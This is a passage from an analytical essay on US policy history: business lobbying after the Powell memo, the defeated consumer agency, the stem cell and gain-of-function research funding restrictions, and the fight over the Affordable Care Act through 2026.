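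Mark Schmitt, a policy analyst, disagrees. In The American Prospect (2005), he points out that most histories of the American right did not mention the memo, and that several of the projects it supposedly inspired were already under way. Joseph Coors, the brewer who helped fund the Heritage Foundation, said the memo had stirred him, but he had already committed to the project that became Heritage. In *The Myth of the Powell Memo* (Washington Monthly, 2016), Schmitt writes that when someone sent the memo to AEI's president, he replied with a speech of his own that he thought was ahead of it. Schmitt thinks the memo became famous around 2001 because liberals wanted a model for building their own institutions. He accepts that the memo led directly to one organization, the Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm for business causes that began in 1973 after the California Chamber took up the idea.

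The Chamber appointed a task force in response to the memo, so Schmitt goes too far when he says that the memo initially went unnoticed. But the task force's best-documented products are lesson plans, newspaper columns and advertisements. Sirota and Maher do not show that the memo led hundreds of companies to open lobbying offices or form PACs, and the new regulations and the election law gave those companies stronger reasons to do so. The memo probably helped the Chamber decide what to do, but it did not start the wider business response.

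### The consumer protection agency

Nader's main goal in the 1970s was a federal agency to represent consumers. It would have taken part in other agencies' proceedings and in court cases, published information and passed on complaints. Sponsors of one version of the bill to create it said the agency could not force companies to change their practices, according to a White House memo, *S. 200, The Senate Consumer Protection Act of 1975* (Kendall, 1975). But the agency could intervene wherever another agency's decision affected consumers, so almost every industry had a reason to oppose it.

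Early versions had overwhelming support. The votes below come from a paper by the Heritage Foundation, which opposed the bill, and from Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress > House > Vote 747*:

| Congress | Vote | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–70 | Senate | 74–4 | The House bill died in committee |
| 1971–72 | House | 344–44 | A Senate filibuster blocked it |
| 1975–76 | House | 208–199 | President Gerald Ford threatened a veto |
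| 1977–78 | House | 189–227 | The bill failed |

In 1977 the agency's prospects looked better than ever. President Jimmy Carter and the House Democratic leaders supported it. Nader led a coalition of 95 consumer, labor, farm and business groups, and threatened to campaign in person against members who gave in to business. In September the Harvard Crimson reported that observers had expected the bill to pass easily until the Chamber organized a huge lobbying effort against it. The bill had cleared its House committee by a single vote, and only after its sponsors agreed that the agency would close after five years.

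The Chamber used its network of local committees to send Congress large volumes of mail. Its allies attacked the agency as more bureaucracy, which was easier to argue in public than the cost to companies. Representative Rahall, a West Virginia Democrat, said he opposed it because government "should be made better, not bigger" (Rahall 1978).

The House rejected the bill on February 8, 1978. Democrats held about two-thirds of the seats, so at least 80 of the 227 votes against it must have come from Carter's party.

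Both sides credited business with the consumer agency's defeat. The next morning, the National Association of Manufacturers told its members that "business deserves all the credit" for making the House see that the red tape was unjustified (message reproduced in Common Dreams, 2023). Nader, in *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat*, blamed campaign contributions, writing that members of Congress had told him they liked the bill but could not risk alienating business donors. Neither source is impartial, because a lobby has reason to exaggerate its power to its members and a defeated campaigner has reason to blame money.

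The veto threat also makes the 1978 vote harder to compare with earlier ones. In 1975 a member could please consumer groups by voting for the agency, knowing that Ford would veto it. Carter was ready to sign the bill, so in 1978 a yes vote could actually create the agency. Some of the support that business lobbying seemed to destroy may never have been firm.

### The groups that had won

Nader kept campaigning, but he made enemies and lost influence in Congress. According to Time, his biggest mistake was a series of profiles of members of Congress that contained many errors. One Democrat listed "name-calling attacks by Ralph Nader" as a "priceless" contribution to his campaign.

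The wider movement also survived. By the early 1990s Greenpeace and Common Cause, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, each claimed hundreds of thousands of members. Grassroots activity had declined after the 1960s, and professional staff, funded by foundations and direct mail, did more of the work. The abortion rights movement changed in a similar way after *Roe*.

Drutman compares the number of lobbyists on each side, using a directory of Washington representatives:

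| Interest | 1981 | 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 7,059 | 12,785 | +81% |
| Unions | 369 | 403 | +9% |
| Public interest groups | 237 | 405 | +71% |

Drutman combines unions and public interest groups and finds that business's advantage grew from about 12 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Unions seem to account for most of that change, because business had about 30 lobbyists for each public interest lobbyist in 1981 and 32 in 2006. Public interest groups therefore grew almost as fast as business did. The directory figures start after the 1970s mobilization, so they can't show how far these groups fell behind business during it.

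### What business reversed and what it stopped

Business won most of its victories in the late 1970s by blocking new proposals. Besides the consumer agency, its lobbyists helped defeat or stall controls on hospital costs, a tax on crude oil and changes to labor law. They also won some new benefits, including lower taxes on capital gains.

They had much less success against existing laws. In 1977 carmakers won later deadlines for reducing emissions, and in 1981 Ronald Reagan required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major new rules. But Congress repealed none of the main laws, and in 1990 it considerably strengthened the Clean Air Act. In one of the clearest reversals of the 1970s, Congress ended regulators' requirement that new cars have a device to stop them from starting until the driver fastened a seatbelt. It did so in 1974 because of angry drivers rather than corporate lobbyists.

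Business could stop a new rule without changing the law behind it, as it did at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 1978 the commission was considering a ban on television advertising aimed at children. Thomas Boggs, a lobbyist for the candy maker Mars, persuaded members of a House committee to adopt an amendment barring the FTC from paying anyone who worked on the ban. The full House removed the amendment but then killed the FTC's funding bill. Two years later, Congress passed a law that blocked the ban.

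In the American system, blocking a bill is easier than repealing a law. Opponents can stop a bill in committee, in either house or at the president's desk, but to repeal a law they have to win at every one of those stages. Business could therefore stop the proposed consumer agency while Democrats ran Congress and the White House, but could not undo the Clean Air Act even under Reagan.

### Vogel's cycle and the case for a lasting shift

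David Vogel, a political scientist, argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that business power rises and falls depending largely on how people see the economy. When they took prosperity for granted, they were willing to impose costs on companies, and when they worried about growth, politicians became more sympathetic to business. Business lost ground from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, recovered until the early 1980s, and then suffered new defeats. Later events fit his view reasonably well. In 1986, after several years of economic recovery, Congress strengthened the law on cleaning up hazardous waste and raised corporate taxes.

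In *Winner-Take-All Politics* (2010), Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson rely on Vogel's book for much of their history of the period, as their notes show, but they see the 1970s as the start of a lasting change in who held power in Washington. Drutman explains that the change might last because, once a company opens a Washington office, its lobbyists teach managers the value of politics and find new things to ask for. In his data on S&P 500 companies, past lobbying strongly predicts current lobbying. These companies' total number of lobbyists rose from 1,475 in 1981 to 2,765 in 2005, although the threat that first brought many of the companies to Washington had faded.

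Drutman and Vogel could both be right, because Drutman measures lobbying effort and Vogel was mainly explaining success. Companies may keep their lobbyists permanently and still win more often in some decades than in others. Drutman's figures also suggest that the response to the 1970s laws was mostly over by 1981. The number of American companies in the Washington directory rose only from 2,120 in 1981 to 2,254 in 1991, then reached 3,670 by 2001. Companies kept the lobbying capacity they had built to fight regulation, but the later surge came when they had little new regulation to fear.

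## Two restrictions on biological research: embryonic stem cells and engineered pathogens

The companies that fought the laws of the 1970s had profits to protect, whereas limits on research threaten scientists' grants and patients' hopes of a cure. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted US federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, and in 2014 Barack Obama's administration stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Neither restriction made the research illegal, so scientists could continue if they found private or state money.

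### The 2001 limit on stem cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any cell in the body. Johnson and Williams (2006), in *Stem Cell Research*, list diabetes and Parkinson's disease among the conditions the cells might help treat. Scientists obtain the cells by destroying an embryo a few days old, usually one left over from fertility treatment. The cells can then multiply in a laboratory as a "line" that other scientists can use. People who believe that embryos have a right to life object to the destruction, and many also object to later work that depends on it.

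Congress had barred federal funding for the destruction of human embryos since 1995 through the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a clause in the annual spending laws. In November 1998, the biologist James Thomson announced that he had derived human embryonic stem cells with private money. In January 1999, a government lawyer advised that the ban did not cover research on stem cell lines derived from embryos, according to The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding*. The Clinton administration adopted this reading but never awarded any money under it, according to BNA Medical Research Law & Policy Report's *Congressional Activity on hESC Research*.

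Bush announced his own policy in a televised address on August 9, 2001. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) said that more than 60 lines already existed and that federal money could support research on them because "the life and death decision has already been made." Scientists could not use federal money to study any line from an embryo destroyed after that date.

| Policy | Research on lines from before August 9, 2001 | Research on later lines | Creating or destroying embryos |
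|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 legal advice | Allowed, but no grants made | Allowed, but no grants made | Barred |
| 2001 policy | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| 2009 order | Allowed if the line meets ethical guidelines | Allowed if the line meets ethical guidelines | Barred |

Bush's policy therefore released the first federal money for this research but capped the supply of cells. Scientists doubted that the supply was as large as he said. One told HeraldNet that he knew of only one or two helpful lines. He said companies held the rights to some of the others and would not share them on terms academic researchers could accept.

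Abortion opponents disagreed about whether they had won. In *Bush Blocks Stem Cell Funding That Would Destroy Embryos*, the National Right to Life Committee accepted the decision, although it had not favoured funding work on the existing lines. Southern Baptist ethicists told Baptist Press they were disappointed Bush had allowed any funding. The policy gave abortion opponents a limit on future embryo destruction but not the full funding ban many wanted, so it only roughly fits the definition of a landmark victory.

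### Patients, scientists and Proposition 71

Stem cells barely came up in the 2000 presidential campaign and became a prominent issue only a few months before Bush's address. Opposition to his decision began the same night. In *President Bush Fails Leadership Test on Stem Cell Research*, a statement for the advocacy group Alliance for Aging Research, Perry (2001) complained that Bush had let down millions of Americans with life-threatening illnesses. The magazine *America* (2001) predicted that pressure would grow to add new lines to the permitted list.

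In Washington, the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research lobbied on behalf of patient groups, universities and scientific societies. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes and whose mother had Alzheimer's disease, led the largest campaign, in California, after the state legislature blocked a $1 billion funding measure. He put about $3 million of his own money into the campaign.

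The result was Proposition 71, a November 2004 ballot measure that authorized $3 billion in bonds, or about $300 million a year for ten years, to fund stem cell research through a new state institute. The campaign said the Bush administration had limited federal funding to about $25 million a year, so California would spend 12 times as much.

Supporters raised far more money than opponents. By late August, supporters had raised $10.7 million and opponents $75,000, according to California Healthline's *Campaigns for, Against Measure To Fund Stem Cell Research*. By the election, supporters had raised more than $25 million and opponents about $400,000, Beliefnet (2004) reported. The supporters' money came from Silicon Valley investors, wealthy parents of sick children, and executives such as Bill Gates. Nearly half of the opponents' money came from Howard Ahmanson Jr., an evangelical millionaire.

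California was an easy place for Olson's theory of collective action to work in the losers' favour. With interest, the bonds would cost about $6 billion over 30 years. Spread across roughly 36 million Californians, that came to

*$6 billion ÷ 36 million people ÷ 30 years ≈ $5.60 per person per year.*

Few people would campaign to save that amount, but a parent of a child with diabetes had a strong reason to support the measure, and a laboratory could hope for a large grant. Most opponents had motives other than saving money. Some were Catholic and anti-abortion groups. The Center for Genetics and Society supported embryonic stem cell research under suitable regulation, but on its campaign website opposing Proposition 71, it objected that the measure gave interested parties control of public money without enough accountability.

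A Field Poll in August found voters almost evenly divided, according to Kaiser Daily Women's Health Policy Report's *California Voters Divided in Support of Ballot Measure* (2004). In November the measure won by 59 to 41 percent. The advertising probably helped, but an August poll is a weak baseline for measuring its effect because many voters have not yet thought about the ballot measure. An exit poll found the measure popular across all ages, races, incomes and levels of education, which suggests that much of its appeal did not depend on the advertisements reaching a particular audience.

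Supporters talked mostly about cures. On election night, Klein said that voters had been able to "change the future of human suffering," according to California Healthline's *California Residents Approve Measure To Fund Stem Cell Research*. Randy Thomasson of the Campaign for California Families called the measure "an empty promise" in Baptist Press (2004) and accused biotech companies of getting taxpayers to fund work that private investors had refused. He was right about the uncertainty, since nobody in 2004 knew which treatments would work. But a promise of cures is hard to disprove before an election, and questioning it can sound like indifference to sick people.

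The state institute outlasted the federal policy that had inspired it. The institute ran out of money for new projects in 2019, and in 2020 voters approved another $5.5 billion, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 14, Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*. The first measure had created an institution and grant holders with an interest in a second one, as research on policy feedback would predict. The vote does not show how much they influenced the result.

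### Two vetoes and the 2009 order

The coalition also won support in Congress. On May 24, 2005, the House passed H.R. 810, which would have allowed federal funding for research on stem cell lines regardless of when scientists had derived them. That day it also passed a bill to collect stem cells from umbilical cord blood, a source that does not require an embryo (Congressional Research Service, 2005). Members who opposed embryo research could therefore vote for a different source of treatments.

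The Senate approved H.R. 810 the following year, and Bush vetoed it. He vetoed a similar bill in 2007. Congress did not override either veto, so the losing side's majorities in both houses could not change the policy while Bush was president.

Obama reversed Bush's funding limit on March 9, 2009, seven weeks after taking office. He did not need a new law because Bush had set the limit by executive decision. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued final guidelines that July and created a registry of eligible lines in December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. Opponents sued, arguing that the Dickey-Wicker Amendment barred the funding, but the suit eventually failed.

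Opponents of the research kept the amendment, which Congresses under both parties have renewed. Obama signed one renewal days after issuing his order, and the order, as quoted by the Federalist Society, authorized research only "to the extent permitted by law." American scientists could now use federal grants to study new stem cell lines, but they still needed private or state money to make them.

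There is little evidence that the winners of 2001 lost because they relaxed. There are no figures for their membership or spending between 2001 and 2009. Their small budget in California could reflect demobilization, but with no earlier budget for comparison, it could equally reflect a judgment that they could not win there. *California OKs stem cell measure* (Oransky) also found little organized opposition, despite the state's budget deficit. In Washington, the winners kept the president's support through two vetoes and then went to court.

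The evidence for loser countermobilization is stronger. Patients and scientists raised a great deal of money, won a statewide vote and helped persuade Congress to pass bills. Within a few years, their effort gave researchers in California an alternative to federal funding. It had less influence over the timing of the federal reversal, which came only after a new president took office.

### The 2014 pause on virus experiments

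Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Some virologists make influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals to learn which natural mutations could lead to a pandemic. Such a virus could itself cause a pandemic if it escaped from a laboratory.

The dispute became public in 2012, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin published experiments on H5N1 bird flu. The teams had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the work led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research. In 2014, government laboratories had accidents with anthrax and bird flu.

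Scientists formed two rival groups that July. The Cambridge Working Group, whose founders included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, wanted to curtail experiments that created potential pandemic viruses, pending a proper assessment of the risks. Scientists for Science, which the virologist Paul Duprex helped found, argued that researchers could do the work safely under existing oversight. Both sides had organized before the government imposed its restriction.

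On October 17, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory system. The pause did not cover ordinary testing of natural viruses or computer modelling. Agencies stopped ongoing work under contracts but only asked researchers with grants to stop. Agency heads could exempt projects urgently needed for public health or national security.

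Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many researchers. The pause affected very few projects. NIH first identified 18 that might fall under it, and by December had let some MERS researchers restart their experiments. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said that 21 studies had been paused and 10 of those exempted, which left 11, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reported that Collins described the remaining 11 as "probably obsolete" by 2017.

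### How the pause ended

The government had said from the start that the pause would last until it adopted a new policy on the research. It planned to give advisers six months to make recommendations and then write the policy in three. The advisers took about 20 months, finishing in June 2016 after commissioning a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and holding two public symposia. The policy took another 18 months.

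On December 19, 2017, more than two years late, the Department of Health and Human Services issued its review rules, known as the P3CO Framework. The rules met the stated condition for ending the pause, and NIH lifted it the same day. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) gave the new framework as the reason.

But the government could meet the condition for ending the pause just by adopting a policy, without showing that the experiments had become safer or that their benefits exceeded their risks. Both groups of scientists could therefore try to influence what the policy would require, even if neither could easily change when the pause would end.

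The framework covered research likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen," meaning a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen whose transmissibility or virulence had been increased. Before NIH could fund such a project, a panel of officials from across the department had to review it against eight criteria, including its scientific quality, the laboratory's ability to respond to accidents, and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

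Critics thought the rules favored the researchers. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that the framework did not explicitly require benefits to outweigh risks. Lipsitch called it "a small step forward" but warned in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that the test for safer alternatives might exclude very little research. For example, a virologist who wants to know for certain whether one particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets has to do the dangerous experiment. Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, would have preferred to see the review process working before the pause ended.

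Collins seemed to agree that little had changed. He called the framework a way of "regularizing the process," because NIH had already been approving some experiments case by case. Duprex was pleased that researchers had some clarity. Kawaoka planned to propose further experiments, and Fouchier hoped to resubmit bird flu proposals that the pause had put on hold.

There is little sign that outside pressure forced the government to end the pause. Researchers argued their case through advisory meetings and exemption requests, and the delay suggests they had limited power to hurry officials. Their critics also stayed active. Lipsitch and Inglesby took part in the long review and criticized its result on the day it appeared. But both camps were small groups of professionals, without membership figures or annual budgets that could show whether their efforts rose or fell.

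### New restrictions since 2025

The dispute continued after the framework. After the COVID-19 pandemic, arguments about whether the virus had come from a laboratory gave critics of gain-of-function research a much larger audience. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent agency that would review risky projects before they received federal funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. In May 2024 the Biden White House issued a broader oversight policy.

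A year later, Donald Trump replaced it with an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research." NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work within two days. In June 2025 the agency told researchers that it would suspend or terminate existing projects that met the order's definition and would not consider exceptions (NIH 2025). By contrast, nearly half of the studies affected in 2014 eventually received exemptions.

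NIH's leaders also gave staff less discretion. Officials at its infectious disease institute had listed projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged did not qualify. NIH's principal deputy director ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to an agency statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

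The permanent policy followed on July 20, 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that are likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. The ban applies to any biological agent, not just the three kinds of virus that the 2014 pause covered.

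A single review body must examine borderline projects and advise whether they can go ahead. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy still does not ban privately funded work, and such a ban would require a new law. On November 17, 2026, Jones Day (2026) reported that a government working group would explore further legislation.

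The suspension that began in 2025 also has an end condition. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects must wait until the government has set up the review body and agencies have published guidance, which NIH promised within 120 days of the policy. Some projects will then go to review, as in 2017, but research that meets the new definition will lose its funding permanently.

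Some critics of the research kept working between the two restrictions. Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky virology, had published weekly essays by the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson since January 2024. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed much of the new ban. But the pandemic and Trump's election probably explain the ban better than the critics' persistence alone, since Lipsitch's side made similar arguments in 2014 and won only a pause with generous exemptions.

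### A public campaign and a dispute among experts

Stem cell researchers had allies that virologists lacked. Millions of Americans had a disease that stem cells might one day treat, or had a relative with one, and some of these people were very rich. Gain-of-function research was meant to improve preparation for a pandemic, which would benefit everyone, but no particular patients were waiting for it. The people who lost most in 2014 were a small number of scientists whose projects stalled.

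The virologists also had less need for a public campaign, because they could apply for an exemption or give evidence to the advisory board, and the pause had a planned end. The exemptions may have weakened the opposition further by removing some of the researchers with the strongest complaints. The 2001 policy had no end date and no exemption process, so its opponents had to find other funding or change the government's policy.

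The virologists got their federal funding back after just over three years, while the stem cell limit lasted seven and a half, even though the public campaign for stem cell research won $3 billion. This comparison does not show that quiet lobbying works better, because the government designed the virology pause as a temporary review, while the stem cell limit expressed a president's moral position.

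The quiet approach may have left virologists poorly prepared when the issue became partisan. So far, their main defenders against the 2026 policy are scientific societies and infectious disease experts rather than a mass campaign. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, argues that the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities instead of prohibiting research "to detect, prevent, and treat illness." This argument resembles the stem cell campaign's appeal to cures, but no patient group has yet made it on the virologists' behalf. Opponents of an AI pause could also appeal to cures.

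## The Affordable Care Act, 2010 to 2026

The Affordable Care Act (ACA), which Barack Obama signed in March 2010, gave millions of people health insurance, so repeal would have taken away something they already had. The patients who campaigned for stem cell research, by contrast, hoped for treatments that did not exist yet.

The law stopped insurers from refusing people who were already ill. Its "individual mandate" imposed a penalty on most people who went without insurance, so that healthy people would buy it too. It subsidized private plans on new online marketplaces and paid states to extend Medicaid to more low-income adults. No Republican in Congress voted for the final bill.

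### The opposition after March 2010

Much of the opposition formed before the law passed in March 2010. Tea Party activists were confronting members of Congress at public meetings in the summer of 2009, while Congress was still writing the bill. National groups with rich donors helped them, including Americans for Prosperity, which the industrialists Charles and David Koch funded. Counting Tea Party activity only from March 2010 would therefore miss much of the movement's growth.

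In November 2010 Republicans gained 63 seats in the House of Representatives and won control of the chamber. The ACA was only one reason. Unemployment was above 9 percent, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Republicans also won many state governments, which later decided whether to expand Medicaid.

The new House majority could not repeal the law while Obama was president, so opponents looked for other ways to attack it. "This bastard has to be killed as a matter of political hygiene," said Michael Greve, a conservative legal scholar quoted in Policy Options (2018). Scheffler (2024) counts more than 2,000 legal challenges in the law's first decade, more than for any other American statute, and over 70 repeal attempts in Congress. The repeal votes are a poor measure of effort, because Republicans risked very little by voting for a bill that Obama would veto.

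The lawsuits were more dangerous. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the mandate by one vote, but it also ruled that states could refuse to expand Medicaid without losing their existing funds. In 2015 it rejected a challenge that would have ended subsidies for 6.4 million people in 34 states. A group of Republican-led states soon asked the courts to strike down the whole law, although Oberlander and Patashnik (2015), in *Conservatives worry that Obamacare is a ‘super-statute.’ It isn’t quite one yet*, had wrongly declared that the last serious legal challenge was over. The Supreme Court dismissed the states' case in 2021.

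The ruling on Medicaid gave opponents their most lasting early success. About half the states at first refused to expand the programme, although the federal government offered to pay the full cost for three years and at least 90 percent after that. Ten states still had not fully expanded it in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Democrats' election rout is poised to dramatically reorder federal health policy*.

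### A weak defence until 2017

Many of the law's supporters expected it to become popular enough that they would not have to defend it. Obama's adviser David Axelrod predicted in 2010 that once Americans knew what was in it, "they're going to be very, very happy with it." Weaver and Oberlander (2015) explain in *Unraveling from Within?* that this expectation came partly from Medicare, which was controversial before it passed and popular afterwards. Five years after the ACA passed, its opponents still had not accepted it.

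The law's timetable made it harder to defend. Some benefits began early, such as the right of adults under 26 to stay on their parents' insurance, but the marketplace subsidies and the Medicaid expansion did not start until 2014. For almost four years, most of the people who would gain insurance had no new coverage to protect. Even after these programs began, many beneficiaries agreed that the law had improved their access to care but judged it along party lines, and some Republicans avoided enrolling.

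This is weak evidence of winner demobilization because it doesn't compare supporters' money or activity before and after March 2010. Surveys from 2010 to 2016 found that strong Democrats and strong Republicans gave health care fairly similar importance when choosing candidates. So Democratic voters had not lost interest, even if their leaders relied too much on the law becoming popular. Obama's veto also gave supporters less reason to campaign.

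Donald Trump's election in 2016 removed that protection, since Republicans now controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress. Within weeks of his inauguration, supporters of the ACA crowded into Republican members' public meetings. Disabled activists later occupied Senate offices, and the main associations of doctors and hospitals opposed the repeal bills.

### How the threat of repeal changed opinion

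In *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu (2022) tested whether the threat of repeal changed people's opinion of the law. In the autumn of 2010 they surveyed 1,200 adults, a national random sample of 1,000 plus 200 working-age people from households with incomes under $35,000. They asked the same questions in 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2018. Of the original group, 691 answered again in 2018, and 524 answered all five times.

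Respondents rated the law from 1 (strongly unfavourable) to 9 (strongly favourable). They also said how much it had affected their family's access to care, and how important health care would be to their vote. In simplified form, the main model was

*rating now = previous rating + party + low income + effect on own access + extra effects of these three in 2018 + controls,*

where each term has its own coefficient. Including the previous rating lets the other terms show what moved people between surveys. The controls were age, sex, race, education and political knowledge.

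Before 2018, strong Democrats' predicted rating of the law was about 2.7 points higher than strong Republicans', or about 0.45 points for each step on a seven-point scale of party identification. The gap narrowed in 2018. Strong Republicans' predicted rating rose from about 3 to about 4, which is still unfavourable, while strong Democrats' rating, at around 6, changed less.

In 2018, support rose 0.65 points more among people on low incomes than among people on higher incomes. It also rose more among people who had noticed little benefit. The coefficient was −0.155 per step on the five-point access scale, so support rose about 0.6 points more among people who reported no effect than among those who reported a large one.

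The threat of repeal also changed what people said would decide their vote. Strong Democrats gave health care much more importance in 2018 than before, and strong Republicans gave it less. This shift probably mattered more to politicians than a one-point rise in a Republican's rating. The repeal attempt mobilized Democrats, even though Republicans had used the promise of repeal to mobilize their own voters.

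The study's main weakness is that its only measure of the threat is whether a response came from the 2018 survey. Anything else that changed opinion of the law after 2016, such as Obama's departure or longer experience of its benefits, would appear in the same coefficients. Mettler and colleagues looked for a similar shift in views on immigration and Social Security spending and found none, which makes a general change in political mood a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out other causes specific to health care. The last survey took place more than a year after repeal failed in the Senate, so the results can't show that a change in opinion stopped repeal.

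### Why repeal failed

Republican leaders had to satisfy members who wanted different things. Reason (2014) described a party that was split over how to take down the law and had no agreed alternative. The same problem returned when the House considered a replacement in 2017. The Heritage Foundation and Americans for Prosperity called the first version "Obamacare Lite." The Freedom Caucus, a group of very conservative House Republicans, refused to support it, so some of the law's strongest opponents delayed the effort to repeal it. An analysis published by LSE (2018) found that membership in the caucus was by far the best predictor of Republican opposition to the bill.

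The House passed a revised bill in May. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would leave 23 million more people without insurance by 2026. Many would have lost coverage they had gained through the ACA, so members of Congress could meet them in their own states and districts. Governors of states that had expanded Medicaid, including some Republicans, stood to lose federal money, and hospitals expected more patients who could not pay.

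In July the Senate rejected a full replacement by 43 votes to 57 and a repeal with a delayed start by 45 to 55. A much narrower bill, which would have ended the mandate penalty but kept the subsidies and the Medicaid expansion, failed by 49 to 51. Full repeal was therefore further from passing than that one-vote margin suggests, although passing the narrow bill could have let the two houses negotiate a larger one.

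Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain were the three Republicans who voted against the final bill. Murkowski's state, Alaska, had expanded Medicaid in 2015. McCain complained that the bill did not replace the ACA with anything better. The vote was so close that the existing benefits, the money for states and hospitals, and the lack of a replacement could each have decided it. The lack of a replacement is the hardest to attribute to the law's defenders. Seven years of opposition had helped Republicans win the power to repeal the ACA, but they still disagreed about what should follow it, much as abortion opponents did after *Dobbs*.

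### What opponents changed

In December 2017 Congress reduced the mandate penalty to zero, starting in 2019. Patashnik and Oberlander (2018), in *After Defeat*, count this as the opponents' one major repeal. They add that conservatives narrowed the law's reach, complicated its implementation and raised doubts about whether it would last. The penalty was an easier target than the subsidies because the people who paid it could see its cost, while its benefit, cheaper insurance for everyone else, was harder to see.

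| Part of the law | What happened | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules protecting people who are already ill | Survived repeal | In force |
| Original marketplace subsidies | Survived lawsuits and repeal | In force, with new limits for some immigrants |
| Medicaid expansion | States won the right to refuse it | Ten states have not fully expanded |
| Mandate penalty | Congress cut it to zero | Still zero |
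| Extra subsidies from 2021 | Congress let them expire | Democrats plan to restore them |

The extra subsidies had been a victory for the law's supporters. In 2021 a Democratic Congress increased help for people who already qualified and offered it to people earning more than four times the poverty level, capping their payments at 8.5 percent of income. Congress later extended this help, but only through 2025. Enrolment rose to a record 21.8 million.

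This time the law's defenders stayed mobilized. Democrats refused to pass a government funding bill without an extension of the subsidies, and the resulting shutdown lasted 43 days. Fortune (2025) reported that a small group of moderate Democratic senators then made a deal to end the shutdown without securing the subsidies. On December 11 the Senate rejected both parties' proposals. The Republican plan, which offered payments into health savings accounts instead, received 51 votes to 48 but needed 60.

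The subsidies expired three weeks later. In January 2026, 17 House Republicans joined Democrats to pass a three-year extension by 230 to 196, according to Michigan Public's *House votes to renew ACA subsidies, as Senate Republicans rebuke Trump* (2026). Senate talks then collapsed, partly over whether subsidized plans could cover abortion. Bernie Moreno, a leading Republican negotiator, still called the 2010 law "an abject failure" at lowering costs, according to Michigan Public's *With an ACA fix uncertain in the Senate* (2026).

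KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) reports that enrolment had fallen by 12 percent by February, to 19.2 million, and that people who signed up were paying 58 percent more on average. Keeping the same plan would have cost an average of 114 percent more, so some people evidently moved to cheaper plans or left. Enrolment was still higher than before the extra subsidies began.

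Healthcare Dive reported that the Trump administration attributed the fall to its campaign against fraudulent enrolment, while experts pointed to higher costs. Fraud control may explain part of the fall, but in KFF's survey of people enrolled in 2025, eight in ten people who had changed or lost coverage cited cost. New Mexico was the only state to replace the federal money in full, and the only one where enrolment rose, by 14 percent. It relied on booming oil and gas revenue, and some economists fear the state's fund will be deep in debt by 2030, according to Mother Jones' *The blue wave is a generational chance to expand (and fund) Obamacare* (2026).

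The expiry date mattered more than the size of either side's campaign, because supporters of a policy that expires have to win again to keep it. In 2017 opponents needed a majority in both houses to take benefits away, and they failed to get one. In 2025 they only had to block a new law to end subsidies that about 20 million people were receiving.

Opponents also passed new cuts. A 2025 law reduced Medicaid spending by nearly $1 trillion and required many adults in the programme to work. The Los Angeles Times' *Affordable Care Act changes* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the administration announced plans to remove another 760,000 people from the marketplaces, alleging that they had enrolled fraudulently or did not exist.

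Democrats won both houses of Congress that November. Their House leaders' agenda includes making the extra subsidies permanent, but Mintz's *Health Care Policy In A Divided Government* (2026) points out that Trump can still veto bills and that most bills need Republican votes in the Senate. Voters had named the cost of health care as a top concern, but the war with Iran and other controversies also hurt Republicans, so the election does not show how many votes changed because of the lost subsidies.

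### The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act

An earlier health law shows that having beneficiaries does not always protect a law from repeal. In July 1988 Ronald Reagan signed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which limited what older Americans had to pay for hospital stays and doctors and added prescription drug coverage. Congress voted to repeal it in November 1989. Congressman Henry Waxman, who regretted the repeal, wrote in *A Catastrophic Attempt to Do Better* (1989) that it passed by about the same overwhelming margin as the original law.

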